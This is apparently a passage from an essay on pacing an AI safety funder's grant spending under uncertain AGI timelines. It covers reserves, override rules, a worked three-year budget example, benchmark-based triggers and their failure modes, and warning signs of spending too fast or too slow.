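Long grants protect grantees, but they limit how far the funder can cut spending. A safe rule is to keep the instalments due in any future year at or below the lowest spending target the funder considers plausible for that year. With $10 billion, the two-scenario rule gives a target of $526 million if credence in the short scenario falls to 30%, and $400 million if it falls to zero. A funder that thinks its credence could fall to 30% but no lower should therefore keep next year's instalments below about $526 million.

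Atlantic's former head of programmes advised checking whether a grant raises a charity's permanent costs. Grants for equipment, buildings and projects with an end date usually don't, but grants for new staff do. An AI safety funder could make one-year grants for computing power and reserve its multi-year commitments for salaries.

### How much to hold back for a warning period

If the $10 billion fund holds $1 billion in reserve for a warning period and spends the rest at the same rate, this year's payments fall from $667 million to $600 million.

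In Cook and Corlouer's short warning period, funders spend 10% of their money in six months. For this fund, that means spending $1 billion at about three times its normal yearly rate. In the early years the fund will still have most of its capital, so the harder problem is finding a use for the money in time.

Atlantic promised $660 million to a single fellowship programme in 2015 and 2016, but it had years to prepare for its last grants. The California project shows how new partnerships can go wrong without such preparation. The funder should ask its strongest grantees now what they would do with twice their budget at a month's notice, and keep enough cash to fund the best plans. Computing power and outside contractors are better suited to such rapid spending than new organisations.

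### Who may override the schedule

A schedule with no exceptions will sometimes be wrong. Atlantic's staff and board later thought the foundation had sometimes stuck to its plans for too long and had been too reluctant to take up new opportunities.

Still, an override is easy to abuse, because founders who own AI shares may prefer to delay spending and grantmakers may prefer a bigger budget. The Gates Foundation's founder chose to move its end date, in consultation with the trustees. But when governments cut foreign aid, the foundation kept to its plans and narrowed its priorities.

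A funder could reasonably let staff exceed the yearly budget by up to 10% and require a board vote for anything larger. Each override should have a written record of the evidence for it and lapse at the next review unless the board renews it. No override should cancel a signed grant.

### A three-year example

A $10 billion fund earns 7% a year and pays its grants at the start of each year. It uses the two-scenario rule, which divides the capital by the expected number of years left. At each review, it resets the average wait to 5 years in the short scenario and 25 years in the long one. Its credence in the short scenario starts at 50%, rises to 70%, and then falls to 40%, so the expected wait is 15 years, then 11, then 17.

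The table compares a funder that moves straight to each new target with one that moves only halfway from last year's payment.

| Year | Credence in short scenario | Capital, full moves | Payment, full moves | Capital, half moves | Payment, half moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $10.00 billion | $667 million | $10.00 billion | $667 million |
| 2 | 70% | $9.99 billion | $908 million | $9.99 billion | $787 million |
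| 3 | 40% | $9.71 billion | $571 million | $9.84 billion | $683 million |
| Total paid | | | $2,146 million | | $2,137 million |

Both funders pay out almost the same total. The funder that makes full moves raises its budget by 36% and then cuts it by 37%, while the other raises it by 18% and cuts it by 13%. But if AGI arrives at the end of year 2, the cautious funder will have given $121 million less than the other at the time when it thought AGI was closest.

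The rule also shows how much it costs to miss the target. With logarithmic returns, K in capital and D expected years left including this one, a payment of x has a value of

ln(x) + (D − 1)·ln(K − x),

which is highest when x is K/D. In year 2 the cautious funder pays 13% less than its target. This does as much harm as losing about $10 million of the fund. In year 3 it pays 18% more than its own target of $579 million, which costs about $9 million. Half moves are therefore better if the sharper swings would waste more than about $19 million, less than 1% of the money paid out over the three years. After a rushed increase and a 37% cut, they probably would.

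This holds only for moderate changes of forecast, because the harm grows much faster than the gap between actual and ideal spending. If credence jumped from 10% to 90%, moving spending only halfway to the new ideal would, in the first year alone, do as much harm as losing about $130 million.

Long grants make the full moves even harder. Suppose every grant pays out in three equal yearly instalments and the fund has been signing $667 million of grants a year. To raise its payments to $908 million in year 2, it has to sign $1.39 billion of new grants that year. In year 3 it owes $686 million on existing grants, which is more than its $571 million target. A funder that moves halfway signs $1.03 billion in year 2 and owes $565 million in year 3, which leaves room for some new grants.

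### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule that changes the budget when a named event happens. A funder might agree to raise its payments if AI systems succeed at least half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Setting the rule beforehand prevents people from arguing about the evidence once they know how it affects their own plans.

A trigger needs a date, because the funder may already expect AI to pass the test eventually. Suppose the funder gives the short scenario a 50% chance. It thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing the test by the end of next year in the short scenario and a 20% chance in the long one. If AI passes by then, the funder's credence in the short scenario should rise to 75%, and if it doesn't, that credence should fall to 33%. For a $10 billion fund, the two-scenario rule then gives $1 billion if AI passes and $545 million if it doesn't.

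So the trigger has to raise the budget when AI passes and lower it when AI doesn't. A funder that only raises its budget, and otherwise leaves it at $667 million, will spend too much on average.

Triggers can fail in at least three ways. One is that the measure saturates, which means it can no longer register improvement. If the test contains no tasks longer than 20 hours, no system can use it to show that it can handle 40-hour tasks. The funder would conclude that AI can't yet handle them and cut its budget to $545 million, perhaps in the year when it should spend $1 billion. The agreement should therefore treat a saturated test as giving no result and require a review.

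Companies may also game a measure by training their systems on tasks that resemble the test, so that scores rise faster than real ability. If gaming raises the chance of a pass in the long scenario from 20% to 50%, a pass should lift the funder's credence only to 55%, and the right payment is about $710 million. A funder that doesn't know about the gaming would pay $290 million too much.

The tester may have a stake in the result too. Coefficient Giving is one of the main funders of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If a funder tied its budget to its own grantee's measurements, readers could reasonably question them, even if the grantee acted properly. It would be better to use two unrelated measures, such as a test of AI programming ability and the revenue of AI companies. Revenue has no upper limit and is hard to fake for long, though a financial bubble can inflate it.

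Funders can also use an unmet trigger as an excuse to wait. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more data. She regrets the delay, because lead damages children's brains permanently. A trigger should lead funders to make a change sooner, and the yearly review should go ahead even if no trigger has been met.

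### Signs that a schedule is failing

Even a careful schedule can go wrong between reviews, and grants and applications often show it before forecasts do.

One sign of spending too fast is a rising share of weak grants. Staff can score each grant when they approve it, then count how many would have missed the previous year's standard. If that share rises from 5% to 20% while the budget doubles, the budget has probably outgrown the supply of good projects. Atlantic guarded against this in its last years by judging each grant on its merits instead of giving each programme a sum to use up.

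Large unspent balances at grantees are another sign. The funder can ask each grantee how many months of costs it holds and compare that with the number planned in the grant agreement. A charity that planned for 12 months and holds 30 may be struggling to hire. More money won't help it yet, but help with recruitment might. The comparison with the agreement matters because a funder that pays early, as Atlantic did in California, creates large balances on purpose.

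Turning away strong applicants can be a sign that a funder is spending too slowly. The budget may be too small, or staff may be short of time, as they are at Coefficient Giving, so staff should record the reason for each refusal. If the funder turns down good projects for lack of money, it should raise its spending target or check its forecast. If it turns them down because nobody had time to assess them, a larger budget will only lengthen the queue.

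A funder can see all three signs in the same year, making weak grants to familiar groups while strong newcomers wait for an answer. Its total spending may then be about right, and it should change how it chooses grants before it changes how much it gives.
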